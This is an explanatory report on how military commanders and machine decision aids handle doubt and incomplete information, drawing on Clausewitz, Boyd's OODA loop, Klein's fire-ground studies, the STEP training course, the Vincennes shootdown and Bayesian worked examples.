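# Doubt and judgement under incomplete information in military decisions by humans and machines

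## What doubt and judgement mean in command

Command in war means directing armed forces towards a purpose, and commanders must make most of their decisions before anyone has all the facts. Some reports arrive late or contradict each other, and others come from people who saw very little or from an enemy trying to deceive. Armed forces have tried to pass some of the work to machines. The US Department of Defense has been interested in automated data processing for command since at least the 1960s, according to E-International Relations (2022).

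In June 1967 General Yeshayahu Gavish commanded the Israeli forces fighting in the Sinai. He did not rely only on the usual reporting system and his radio link to his three divisional commanders. A signals staff listened around the clock to the divisions' own radio networks and sent him written reports. Some of his officers followed the two northernmost divisions in half-tracks and described what they saw. Gavish also visited units by helicopter to look his subordinates in the eye and hear their tone of voice. At times he listened to their radio traffic himself, and he later said that this once enabled him to correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle forming at Brigadier Gonen's headquarters. The historian Martin van Creveld describes these methods in *Command in War*. The American air force colonel John Boyd included the passage on a slide in *Organic Design for Command and Control*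 (2026 edition), a briefing whose last known printed version dates from 1987.

The story rests on the word of a general who won, so it is weak evidence that his method works, but it does show the problem clearly. Gavish could judge the battle only from several accounts, at least one of them wrong, and he had to choose between them while the fighting went on.

### Five kinds of ignorance, and what doubt is

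Incomplete information is information that is missing, late, unreliable, contradictory or deliberately false at the time of decision. The phrase covers several different troubles. Suppose that a patrol reports enemy tanks leaving a village which a brigade has orders to take. The brigade commander may be ignorant of any of these:

1. The facts. Are the tanks leaving, how many are there, and did some stay behind? Further observation can settle this, if there is time.
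2. The reliability of the source. Perhaps the patrol saw the tanks, or perhaps it passed on what a farmer said. A second report helps only if it does not come from the same farmer.
3. The enemy's intention. The movement fits a retreat, and it fits a lure equally well. No camera can photograph a purpose, and the enemy commander may not have settled on one yet.
4. The effect of an action. If the brigade pursues, the enemy may break, or may turn and fight. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, takes this point from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz: in war one acts on something that reacts, so even a full account of the present does not fix the outcome.
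5. Whether the possibilities considered include the true one. The staff may argue about retreat and lure all night while the tanks are on their way to attack a neighbouring brigade. The probabilities that the staff give to retreat and to lure can add up to 100 per cent and still leave out what is happening.

More sensors help considerably in establishing facts but less in judging intentions. They may not help with a possibility nobody has thought of, because nobody will point a sensor at it.

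Doubt is something a commander does about incomplete information. He treats his own belief or plan as possibly wrong, in a way that affects what he does next. A commander who says "of course, I could be mistaken" but then changes nothing (sends no patrol, keeps no reserve, asks no further question) has not doubted in this sense.

A commander who doubts an estimate questions what it rests on. For example, a commander may put an attack's chance of success at 95 per cent, but ask what supports that figure and hold back a battalion in case it is unfounded. Doubt is different from assigning a low probability, since another commander may give an attack one chance in three, order it because waiting would be worse, and have no doubts about the estimate. Doubt is also easy to confuse with fear, which concerns harm to one's body or career. A frightened officer may be quite certain that the plan is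 right. Indecision is a failure to choose, whereas doubt often ends in a good choice, such as attacking with a way back left open.

In this report, reconsideration means reopening a settled belief or decision. Uncertainty tolerance is the ability to keep functioning while important facts are unknown, without deciding too early or becoming unable to decide. Judgement means deciding what matters and what to do when neither rules nor data settle it. Writers on war often use "judgement" more narrowly, to mean the skill of telling true reports from false ones.

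### Clausewitz on false reports and the courage to decide

That narrower skill is the subject of a short chapter on information in Book One of Clausewitz's *On War*, an unfinished treatise published after his death in 1831. He writes that much of the information a commander receives is contradictory, even more is false, and most is doubtful. He dismisses the textbook advice to trust only what is certain as "a miserable book comfort". Instead, he asks commanders to judge which reports to believe, with the law of probability as their guide.

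The chapter's best observation is that an inexperienced officer is lucky when his reports contradict each other, because the contradiction makes him examine them more closely. He is much worse off when each report supports and adds to the last, until he decides in haste and then finds that every one was a lie, an exaggeration or a mistake. Clausewitz's explanation is that timidity multiplies untruths and that people believe bad news more readily than good. One can add that reports may agree simply because they share a source. Five reports that all originate with one frightened sentry carry the weight of one, and the officer who receives them usually cannot tell that they share an origin.

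Clausewitz advises a commander who is neither cheerful by nature nor seasoned by war to deliberately favour hope over fear. This is sensible as long as the errors are mostly pessimistic, as he says they are, but it would make things worse against an enemy who plants good news.

Clausewitz writes in *On War* (Book One, Chapter 3, on the genius for war) that three-fourths of the things on which action depends lie in clouds of uncertainty. The fraction is a figure of speech. He is more exact about why new information so often fails to help. It arrives a little at a time, and each piece corrects one premise. That is seldom enough to overturn the plan, but it is enough to make the commander hesitate, so he becomes less sure as he learns more.

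Clausewitz describes two qualities that a commander needs to deal with this uncertainty. The first is *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance. The term originally meant a quick estimate of time and space on a battlefield, but Clausewitz extends it to the mind's eye, which rapidly discovers a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long study. The second is determination, the courage to follow the faint light that *coup d'oeil* provides. "Determination" is the word in Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation, while J. J. Graham's older one uses "resolution". It is courage in the face of responsibility rather than physical danger, and its role is to remove "the torments of doubt" and the dangers of delay when the commander lacks sufficient grounds for a choice.

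For Clausewitz, a commander who has sufficient grounds to act, or believes he has, shows no determination by acting, because he has no doubts to overcome. An officer who charges without reflection shows none either, even if he charges in the right direction. Clausewitz does not attribute all indecision to stupidity or cowardice, since some people with the keenest perception and no fear of responsibility still cannot decide. In his account, a determined person first recognises that he must take a risk, then lets his fear of wavering overcome all his other fears. He also noticed that officers who were bold in junior ranks sometimes lose this quality on promotion, when they begin to see the consequences of a wrong decision.

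A commander has to doubt, or he will believe five reports that all come from one sentry. He also has to stop doubting, or he will never give an order. Clausewitz held that no important undertaking ever went ahead without its commander having to subdue new doubts at the moment of execution. But determination only ends the discomfort of doubt, without making the belief any truer. *Coup d'oeil*, the commander's quick insight, is supposed to supply the truth, yet a quick insight and a quick mistake feel much the same to the person having them. Clausewitz partly concedes this when he writes that military genius shows in the average result and not in a single lucky success. A historian can apply that test to a whole career, but it gives little help to a commander who has to decide now. Clausewitz's advice to that commander leans towards ending doubt. In doubtful cases, he should keep to his first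 opinion until a clear conviction forces him to change it.

### Boyd's loop

Clausewitz described qualities of mind, but twentieth-century soldiers wanted a description of the process. They usually modelled it as a command cycle, a repeated sequence of gathering information, interpreting it, deciding and acting. The best known is Boyd's OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Boyd flew the F-86 fighter in Korea, and *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces the idea from air combat through two decades of briefings on strategy. For example, a fighter pilot sees the other aircraft dip a wing, takes this for the start of a hard turn, picks a counter-move and makes it. The move changes the positions of both aircraft, and so what he sees next.

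Orientation is the step of interpreting the dipped wing as "a hard turn". Boyd defines it as the images, views or impressions of the world that come from heritage, culture, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. He calls it the *Schwerpunkt* of the loop, a German military word for the point of main effort, because it shapes the other three steps. It governs where a commander looks, which options occur to him and which moves feel natural. A mistaken orientation is therefore hard to catch, because the commander will also tend to look in the wrong places for signs of his mistake.

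Boyd's own diagram, in the corrected version for *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, labels the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test". Feedback arrows run from both back to observation, which feeds orientation. A decision in this model is a guess that the action tests, and the result can change the commander's view of the situation before his next decision. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", start from orientation. One runs back to observation, and the other runs straight to action, with no explicit decision in between. Practised people do act this way, which is much of the reason they are fast. But a commander who takes this direct route has not stated a hypothesis, so he has not said in advance what result would count against his judgement. The diagram also does not specify how much contrary evidence should be enough to reopen a settled view.

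In *Organic Design*, Boyd uses the word "doubt" only for something to inflict on the enemy. It comes second, after uncertainty, in a list that descends through mistrust and confusion to panic and chaos. Price (2023) argues in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that even mild doubt helps the attacker by slowing the opponent's orientation and worsening his decisions, whether or not he panics. Boyd left room for doubt on his own side but wanted to keep out mistrust between colleagues. His account of orientation includes "rejection", the discarding of images that do not match the world, and he thought that a command system that forces its members to look inward will break down. Gavish could question the picture at Gonen's headquarters without treating Gonen as an enemy, and the slide about Gavish illustrates this sort of cross-checking.

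INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) rejects as an over-simplification the popular claim that "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Boyd spoke of getting "inside" an opponent's loop, and Pietrucha (2016), a former F-4 and F-15 crewman, explains the metaphor in *Living With Fog and Friction*. Turning inside another aircraft is not necessarily a matter of speed, since the faster aircraft often makes the wider turn. The important thing is to produce effects that the enemy finds hard to react to. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, also treats the simple, sequential circle as a misconception that loses much of the model's value.

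Boyd is partly to blame, though, for readers' belief that the loop is about speed. His slides quote Napoleon on never losing a minute and a German general on the advantage of each minute gained. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that he was still describing the loop as four steps in a line as late as 1989, and drew the full diagram only in the 1990s. The diagram cannot settle the separate dispute over whether a faster tempo wins battles.

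### What the loop leaves out at higher levels

A fighter pilot observes, orients, decides and acts alone, while a corps commander relies on other people for parts of that loop. As the loop scales up, Pietrucha argues, it becomes a network of loops that depends on communications. The brain is good at filtering out errors from its own senses but much worse at filtering out bad data from other sources, so the higher the headquarters, the more open it is to deception, interruption and misunderstanding.

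Daniels (2021) raises three objections in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*. One is the doubt about scale. The others are that talk of outpacing the enemy's loop encourages commanders to assume the enemy reasons as they do, and that attention to speed distracts from the quality and timing of decisions. Other critics, including James Hasik and Jim Storr, go further. In Johnson's summary, they argue that the loop adds little that is new or useful outside air combat, least of all in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies, and that nobody has stated it in a form that evidence could refute. Defenders such as Frans Osinga answer that Boyd never meant to offer a tested theory, and that the loop is an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt.

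The defence is fair to Boyd, but an analogy that no evidence could refute is no reason to believe that the side with the quicker cycle will win, and armed forces have often used it as one. The defence also protects only the full version of the model. *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, a study by Polk, an American army officer, found that most of the US services had taken just the four steps into their doctrine, as a handy description of command and control. The Marine Corps was the exception. Criticism of the simple loop therefore applies to something that soldiers really use.

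The most constructive criticism of Boyd comes from admirers such as the retired Marine officers Greenwood and Hoffman. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, they accept his ideas about uncertainty and adaptation but argue that a strategic headquarters needs more. They say strategy depends less on fast decisions than on finding the right problem. Allies, staffs and specialists have to build an understanding together, and they must assess risk explicitly, a step missing from Boyd's diagram. Greenwood and Hoffman replace his loop with four parts: discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring. Discovery replaces observation because they want a headquarters to search actively for the "known unknowns", whereas a pilot can mostly take in what is in front of him.

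### Writing doubt down: the staff planning process

Large headquarters already have a procedure for group decisions of this sort. The US Army's version, the Military Decision-Making Process, has seven steps, from receiving a mission to producing orders. In between, the staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, play each one through against a simulated enemy, compare them and put one to the commander for approval. Along the way, they record what they do not know in three kinds of entry. The examples continue the village case.

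| Entry | What it records | Where the staff write it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Something unproven that the staff treat as true so that planning can go on | In the mission analysis, and then in the plan's account of the situation | The bridge south of the village will carry tanks |
| Information requirement | A question whose answer the commander needs for a decision | First in the mission analysis, later in the order's instructions to all units | Has the enemy reserve left its camp? |
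| Decision point | A place and time at which the commander expects to make a key choice | In the decision support matrix, which comes out of playing the plan through | When the lead battalion reaches the river, commit the reserve or hold it |

In a military plan, an assumption marks a belief as provisional, an information requirement assigns someone to check it, and a decision point sets a time when the answer can still change the plan. If these are linked, so that a question about the enemy reserve is answered before the battalion reaches the river, the headquarters can doubt in an orderly way without depending on any one officer's temperament.

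Greenwood and Hoffman list forgotten assumptions among the main pitfalls of strategy. Their example is a plan that takes for granted a foreign country's permission to use its bases. Planners have to keep track of such assumptions and test them against events, sometimes for years. American planning for a war with Japan went on for thirty-five years.

The decision-point matrix is in effect a spreadsheet that pairs likely events with prepared decisions. An article in E-International Relations describes how hard it is during an operation to tell whether the conditions for a row have been met, with reports pouring in and an enemy working to mislead. It also cites the sociologist Anthony King's worry that decision points are inflexible and can build faults into how a headquarters makes decisions. The fifth kind of ignorance is most damaging here. If the tanks are leaving the village for a reason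 the staff never considered, the matrix has no row for it, and a busy officer will be tempted to pick the closest row.

### The kinds of machine

Four kinds of machine now take part in this work. A sensor classifier labels an image, a radar return or a sound as, for example, a "tank" or "lorry", usually with a score attached. A decision-support system sorts information, proposes targets or plans, or recommends actions to a person who decides. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which a staff can use to summarise reports, answer questions or draft a course of action. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In Raska's scheme of the command cycle, machines sense in the observe phase, fuse data and find patterns in the orient phase, offer decision aids in the decide phase and carry out orders at machine speed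 in the act phase. Public argument has mostly been about the weapons, and E-International Relations objects that this treats a decision as a single moment with a person either in charge of it or not. A decision is the result of a process, and software used at any point in that process affects it. Daniels illustrated the gap between the early phases in 2021, when image recognition worked poorly outside certain conditions and recognising an object's form did not reveal its purpose. One machine's output can also become another's input. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank with a score of 0.6, a decision-support system puts the tank on a list, and a language model writes the list into a plan in confident prose. The commander who reads the plan will see a tank, but will not see the score unless somebody designed the software to pass it on.

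## Forming an account of the situation and questioning it

A commander has to turn a list of vehicles, and whatever else he has heard, into an account of what the enemy is doing. Standard theories of decision-making assumed that a careful person would list the possible explanations and compare them, then choose a response in the same way. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began asking people who make urgent decisions for a living how they made them.

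### Recognising a situation

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 American fire officers who had 23 years' experience on average. The US Army sponsored the study. Each officer described a difficult incident in full. The interviewers then went back over it with him along a timeline, looking for moments at which he could have done something else. They examined 156 of these decision points across all the interviews.

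At 127 of these points, or 81 per cent, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. At 11 he had to devise a response. At only 18, just under 12 per cent, did he compare two or more options. Eight of those 18 came from one fire at an oil pumping station that burned for about a week. The local officers had no experience of such a fire, so they discussed their decisions in groups. Without that fire, options were compared at 10 of 134 points.

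Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes the model that came out of these interviews, the recognition-primed decision model. It works as follows:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation. With it come expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter, reasonable goals and a typical response.
2. If the situation is unclear, or if something happens that he did not expect, he stops to diagnose it. He builds a story that explains the pieces of information, or one story for each competing interpretation, and asks which is the most consistent and plausible.
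3. He imagines carrying out the typical response in this particular place. If it would work, he does it. If he sees a flaw he tries to repair it, and if he cannot, he moves on to the next most typical response.

He considers options one at a time and stops at the first that will do, so he never needs to compare them.

Doubt arises at the second step. One officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the rear. The water had less effect than it should have, and he noticed that the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch, because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they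 normally do. He doubted his first account of the fire even though he had no other to replace it.

The model depends heavily on the first option being a good one. Klein and three colleagues tested this with 16 skilled chess players, who thought aloud over four positions. Grandmasters had already scored the moves, awarding points to 20 of the 124 legal ones, about one in six. Of the 64 first moves that the players mentioned, 41 had earned points. That is far better than chance, but the other 23 had earned none, which is a good reason to have a third step.

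Kaempf, Klein, Thordsen and Wolf (1996) used the method to interview US Navy officers about real encounters with aircraft and boats whose intentions were unknown. Many had served on cruisers with Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. According to Klein, the captains and their tactical action officers, who direct the fighting on the captain's behalf, compared options less than 5 per cent of the time. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) had earlier analysed how such officers worked out what was happening, rather than how they decided what to do. Matching events to known patterns accounted for 87 per cent of the exchanges of information, and building a story for 12 per cent.

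These percentages are less reliable than they look. The fire officers rarely thought they were making choices, so the researchers had to infer the decision points. When an officer could think of no alternative, the researchers asked what a novice might wrongly have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. The share of decisions that involved a comparison therefore depends partly on how many decision points they counted. Nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. Officers may also have forgotten options they considered for less than a second. Klein and colleagues did take one good precaution by looking first for evidence of deliberate comparison and considering other descriptions only when they found none.

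Interviews of this kind also cannot show that recognition leads to good decisions. The fire study examined how officers decided but did not assess whether they were right. Klein treats the strategies of experienced people as the standard for everyone else, which assumes that experience has taught them well. Chess players soon find out when a move was bad, but a general may command in only one war, against one enemy, and never learn which of his beliefs were false. Some experienced soldiers also do not fit the model. Serfaty (1993) found that experienced army planners saw the situation as more complex than their juniors did, had less confidence in their solutions and felt they needed more time.

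### Finding fault with the account

Serfaty's planners also seem to have been skilled at criticising what they had just recognised. Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf included this skill in their 1996 recognition/metacognition model. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) explains the model with nine incidents from the interviews by Kaempf and colleagues. The two models therefore rest partly on the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

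In this model recognition comes first and supplies an account. The officer then looks for three kinds of fault in it:

- A gap. Speed and height suggest a military aircraft, which leaves open whether the pilot means to attack.
- A conflict. The aircraft is heading for the ship, as an attacker would, but slowly, as a routine patrol would.
- An unexamined assumption. A turn towards the ship looks hostile only if the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

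He can respond by collecting more information, searching his memory, or changing an assumption to see what follows. Before doing any of this, he applies a "quick test" of whether the delay is acceptable, whether a mistake would have serious consequences, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or puzzling. Unless all three are true, he should probably act at once on what he has recognised.

Cohen and colleagues object to the textbook alternative, Bayesian probability, which assigns each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. They argue that nobody can visualise or plan for an aircraft that is 70 per cent hostile, which is a reasonable objection about how people think. They also argue that the method averages out conflicting evidence, whereas an experienced officer asks which mistaken assumption produced the conflict. Only crude models average out conflicts, however.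 A better model includes the chance that a report is false or belongs to another aircraft, and raises that chance when two reports conflict.

The model became a training course called STEP, in which officers build a story, test it, evaluate it and plan in case it is wrong. The main example is a real incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on radar at close range, flew towards a US ship, did not answer radio warnings and then began to circle.

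The tactical action officer suspected that a Libyan pilot had flown in low to strike before the ship was ready. When he tested this story, he found two facts that did not fit. The aircraft was circling, which an attacker would not stop to do, and it was giving off no radar signals. He kept the story at first by supposing that the pilot's radar had broken, which explained both facts. But an attacker with a broken radar would hardly circle in plain view. The captain tried a different story, that this was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, flying the triangular pattern that signals a return to the fleet. He had to assume that the pilot was flying the triangle very badly, but he still found this story easier to believe, and he was right. In case he was wrong, he kept watching the aircraft and readied his weapons.

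Almost any account of real events needs some extra assumptions to fit the facts, so an officer should not reject one over a single awkward fact. He has to compare how much he must assume to keep each account. To bring out these assumptions, the instructor tells trainees that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false, although every observation behind it is true, and they must explain how. The instructor then rules out their explanation and demands another. In one exercise, two Iranian fighters circle in broad daylight, and trainees at first think no attacker would behave that way. After a few rounds, they suggest that the pilots might be planning to fire from a distance, drawing attention away from another attack, or waiting for other aircraft to join them. The ship's crew can check several of these possibilities.

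Cohen and colleagues tested the course in a study of 95 officers. At Newport, Rhode Island, 40 officers trained for 90 minutes, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem-solving and discussed their jobs. At Monterey, California, 35 officers trained for four hours over two weeks, with no control group. Before and after these sessions, each officer followed a simulated naval encounter that stopped three times. At each stop, the officer judged the intent of one aircraft or vessel, defended that judgement, listed alternatives and conflicting evidence, and described what to do next.

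| Measure | Newport: trained officers against controls | Monterey: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting items noticed per stop | 1.4 against 0.9 | 1.6, then 2.6 |
| Explanations offered for the conflict | 0.68 against 0.40 (not statistically reliable) | 2.6, then 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments per stop | 3.6 against 3.3 (not statistically reliable) | 2.7, then 3.8 |
| Officers with a contingency plan for firing | 13% against 6% | Not analysed |
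| Agreement with the expert, first scenario | 77% against 43% | 60%, then 81% (reliable at one stop of three) |
| Agreement with the expert, second scenario | No change | No change |

The training clearly taught officers to look for problems with their assessments. It is less certain that it made them more accurate. Accuracy rose in only one of the two scenarios at each school. The retired officer who designed the scenarios judged accuracy, so an "accurate" assessment was one that agreed with his. Because the questions explicitly asked for alternatives and conflicting evidence, the results show that trained officers can produce these on request, but they may not do so unprompted in a crowded control room. At Monterey, some of the gain may have come from using the simulator a second time.

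The officers' confidence did not fall. The gap between their ratings of the most likely and second most likely explanations grew by about 13 per cent at Newport and 20 per cent at Monterey, though neither increase was statistically reliable. Although officers could not fire weapons or lose a ship in these simulations, the results are some evidence against the fear that training in doubt makes officers indecisive.

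### A command cycle that begins with criticism

STEP trains one officer at a time, but a headquarters also needs to divide the work of doubting among many people. For this purpose, Bryant, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, proposes a command cycle in *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model* (2004) to replace Boyd's four steps with critique, explore, compare and adapt (CECA).

The cycle uses two pictures of the battle. The conceptual model is the plan, described as a series of situations the commander wants to bring about, and the situation model is the best current account of how things are. In the critique phase, the staff ask which parts of the plan would ruin it if they proved false. For the brigade at the village, a pursuit might fail if the bridge will not carry tanks or if the enemy reserve has moved. In the explore phase, the headquarters looks for the answers and filters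 other incoming reports. Bryant calls the active part of this search a "directed telescope", van Creveld's term for trusted officers whom a commander sends to look at something for him, much as Gavish did in Sinai. The compare phase sets the two models side by side. In the adapt phase, the commander can ignore a difference that hardly matters, change his method or change his goal. Action continues throughout the cycle and has no phase of its own.

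Bryant argues that evidence against a plan is more useful than evidence for it, because only contrary evidence leads a commander to change anything. His cycle therefore gives a headquarters a reason to look for signs that its plan is wrong. His criticism of Boyd is less fair. He objects that the OODA loop merely reacts to events and treats perception as taking in data, which is true of the four bare steps but not of Boyd's full diagram.

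In CECA, the plan determines both the questions and what the filter lets through, so a headquarters may screen out an important fact because nobody expected it to matter. Bryant admits this risk and calls for a balance between being overloaded and being surprised, but he does not say where that balance lies. He argues from general findings in psychology and reports no trial of a headquarters that used the cycle.

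### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's official investigation, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare what the crew remembered with tapes of the ship's computer data.

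The airliner left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily throughout its flight and was passing about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots when the ship fired. Its transponder, which answers radar signals with a code, was sending a civil one. But crew members in the combat information centre, the room from which they fought the ship, identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them and gaining speed.

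The mistake seems to have begun when an operator reported a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code the crew associated with F-14s. The tapes contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up a military aircraft at the airfield.

From then on, the crew repeated "F-14" as a fact, without mentioning the reading it came from, and each repetition made it sound better established. The identification also fitted what they expected, because intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark, the year before.

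The altitude should have revealed the error, since an aircraft that is climbing steadily is not diving to attack. But the large screens showed where an aircraft was and what the crew had labelled it, without its height. To see whether it was climbing, an operator had to read a number from a small display, remember it and compare it with a later one, all during a gun battle. The system held the right figures, but nobody had the job of checking them against what people were saying. Some later analyses also describe a confusion over track numbers. The ship first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131, after which the old number passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

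Fogarty's report attributes much of the error to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once a key crew member believed the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted later data to fit. This is a guess about a man's mind, made afterwards by a navy investigating its own ship, and it is hard to test. The tapes differ from the crew's reports whether or not the explanation is right.

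An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged him, but nobody looked for evidence that would settle the question. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He had detected no attack radar and knew that F-14s had little ability to strike ships. STEP trains officers to notice these weaknesses in a story of hostile intent, and Rogers could have noticed them even while believing the aircraft was an F-14.

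Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Applying the quick test might well have led him to stop thinking and act, because delay seemed so dangerous. But taking two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have used very little of that time. The navy later set up a research programme on decisions under stress, which included the STEP experiments.

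### Rival explanations in machines

To do better than that crew, a machine would need to consider several explanations at once, record what each depends on, and look for the observation that would distinguish them. Engineers have had methods for parts of this for decades. One is Donald Reid's multiple hypothesis tracking (1979), which addresses a common radar problem, uncertainty about which detection belongs to which object. The program keeps several complete pairings of detections with objects, rescores them as new detections arrive, and discards the least likely. On the Vincennes, one pairing would have assigned the military reply to the approaching aircraft and another to something at the airfield. As the aircraft continued to climb, the evidence for the second pairing would have grown.

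Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) records each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it, so that when an assumption fails, the program can withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. In such a system, a label such as "F-14" would have stayed linked to the one brief reading that supported it.

Once the explanations have probabilities, a program can calculate which observation to seek next. Suppose an officer thinks an attacker and an airliner equally likely. An attacker would ignore a radio warning 90 per cent of the time, but an airliner might ignore it 60 per cent of the time, because its pilots may not be listening on that frequency. Silence therefore raises the probability of an attack only from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that an attacker at this range would be climbing 10 per cent of the time, and an airliner 95 per cent. Seeing the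 aircraft climb would cut the probability of an attack from 50 to just under 10 per cent, while seeing that it is not climbing would raise it to about 95 per cent.

The usual measure of an observation's value is the expected fall in entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each explanation. Entropy is 1 bit when two explanations are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With these invented figures, the radio call would reduce entropy by about 0.09 bits on average and the altitude check by about 0.62, so a program should tell the crew to check the altitude. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find realistic probabilities and to make sure that the list includes the true explanation.

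In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) to try to extend this approach from radar tracks to news and intelligence. The software was meant to take in text, speech, images and video in several languages and turn them into a network of people, places and events. It would then use the network to assemble competing accounts of what had happened, each with a confidence score and links to its source documents. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the evaluations. Early evaluations used material on the 2014 conflict in Ukraine, including the destruction of the airliner MH17, about which different outlets published incompatible stories.

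AIDA's published results are strongest on the first half of that task. The GAIA system (Li et al., 2020) extracted detailed information from several media and languages and ranked first in NIST's 2019 evaluation. *Query-Focused Scenario Construction* (Wang, Durrett and Erk, 2019) addresses the second half with a program that starts from a query and selects, from a mixture of conflicting accounts, events that could all belong to the same account. Trained on artificial mixtures of news articles, the program clearly beat earlier methods on real news topics that people had sorted by hand. But it separates accounts that journalists have already written, which is easier than thinking of one that nobody has proposed. Neither result shows that such software helps analysts reach truer accounts.

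Whether or not machines can reason to the best explanation, language models can suggest explanations that no programmer listed, though they still miss many. In *HypoBench*, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked four models for hypotheses that would explain sets of data. The researchers had generated some of the data from rules they wrote themselves, so they could count how many of the rules the models found. In the harder cases, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8 per cent of the rules. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The proportion of true explanations missing from the list matters most to a commander, because a long and varied list can look complete.

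The closest published parallel to STEP is in medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into an exercise in which a doctor or a program starts with a short description and has to ask for every further fact or test. In their system a language model plays several roles, including one that keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, one that chooses the tests that would best separate them, and one that acts as devil's advocate. With OpenAI's o3 model the system diagnosed 80 per cent of the cases correctly, against an average of 20 per cent for 21 practising doctors, who had to work without reference books or search engines. Without the roles, o3 was almost as accurate, at about 79 per cent, but spent far more on tests.

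A military headquarters would value that economy, since a patrol or drone sent to check one explanation is unavailable to check another. But each of the medical cases had a known answer, and none included a deliberately falsified blood test. An enemy can plant the observation that a program is most likely to ask for, so it is important to test these programs with contradictory reports. Tracing an explanation to its sources also remains a problem. A language model asked for the source of a claim can name a plausible but wrong one, so the surrounding software has to keep the links to the original reports, as de Kleer's system kept links to its assumptions.

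## Judging how sure to be

A commander with an account of the situation must decide how far to believe it. A captain deciding whether to fire needs to know whether the chance that an aircraft is hostile is nearer 20 per cent or 90, even if, as Cohen and colleagues objected, nobody can plan for an aircraft that is 70 per cent hostile. Probability theory gives him a rule for revising that estimate as reports arrive.

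### How evidence should move confidence

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft. In these waters one such aircraft in five has turned out to be hostile, so the officer on watch starts at 0.2. Statisticians call this the prior probability, the figure he holds before he looks at the evidence about this aircraft. He calls it by radio and nobody answers. He thinks a hostile pilot would ignore the call with probability 0.9 and a civil pilot with probability 0.3. (Civil pilots here listen to the right frequency more often than in the earlier example.)

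Picture 100 such aircraft. Twenty are hostile, and 18 of those stay silent. Eighty are civil, and 24 of those stay silent. So 18 of the 42 silent aircraft are hostile, and the officer should now be at 18/42, or 0.43. In symbols, with H for hostile, C for civil and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | C) P(C)]

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that an aircraft is hostile. The aircraft stays silent, which the officer would expect with probability 0.9 from an attacker and 0.3 from an airliner. Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is hostile to 0.43. An operator then reports that the aircraft is descending, which the officer would expect with probability 0.8 from an attacker and 0.2 from an airliner. Applying the rule again gives 0.75. The calculation is quicker in odds. The officer began at 1 to 4, silence is three times as likely from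 a hostile aircraft, and descent is four times as likely, so the odds become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1.

Suppose instead that the officer remembers the Vincennes and thinks there is an even chance that the report is noise, such as a misread number or another aircraft's height. The officer also assumes that noise comes out as "descending" half the time, whatever the aircraft is. A hostile aircraft would then produce this report with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65, and a civil one with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.35. The report now multiplies the odds by less than two instead of by four, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 0.58. The officer can therefore include doubt about the source in the calculation without having to either believe the report or discard it.

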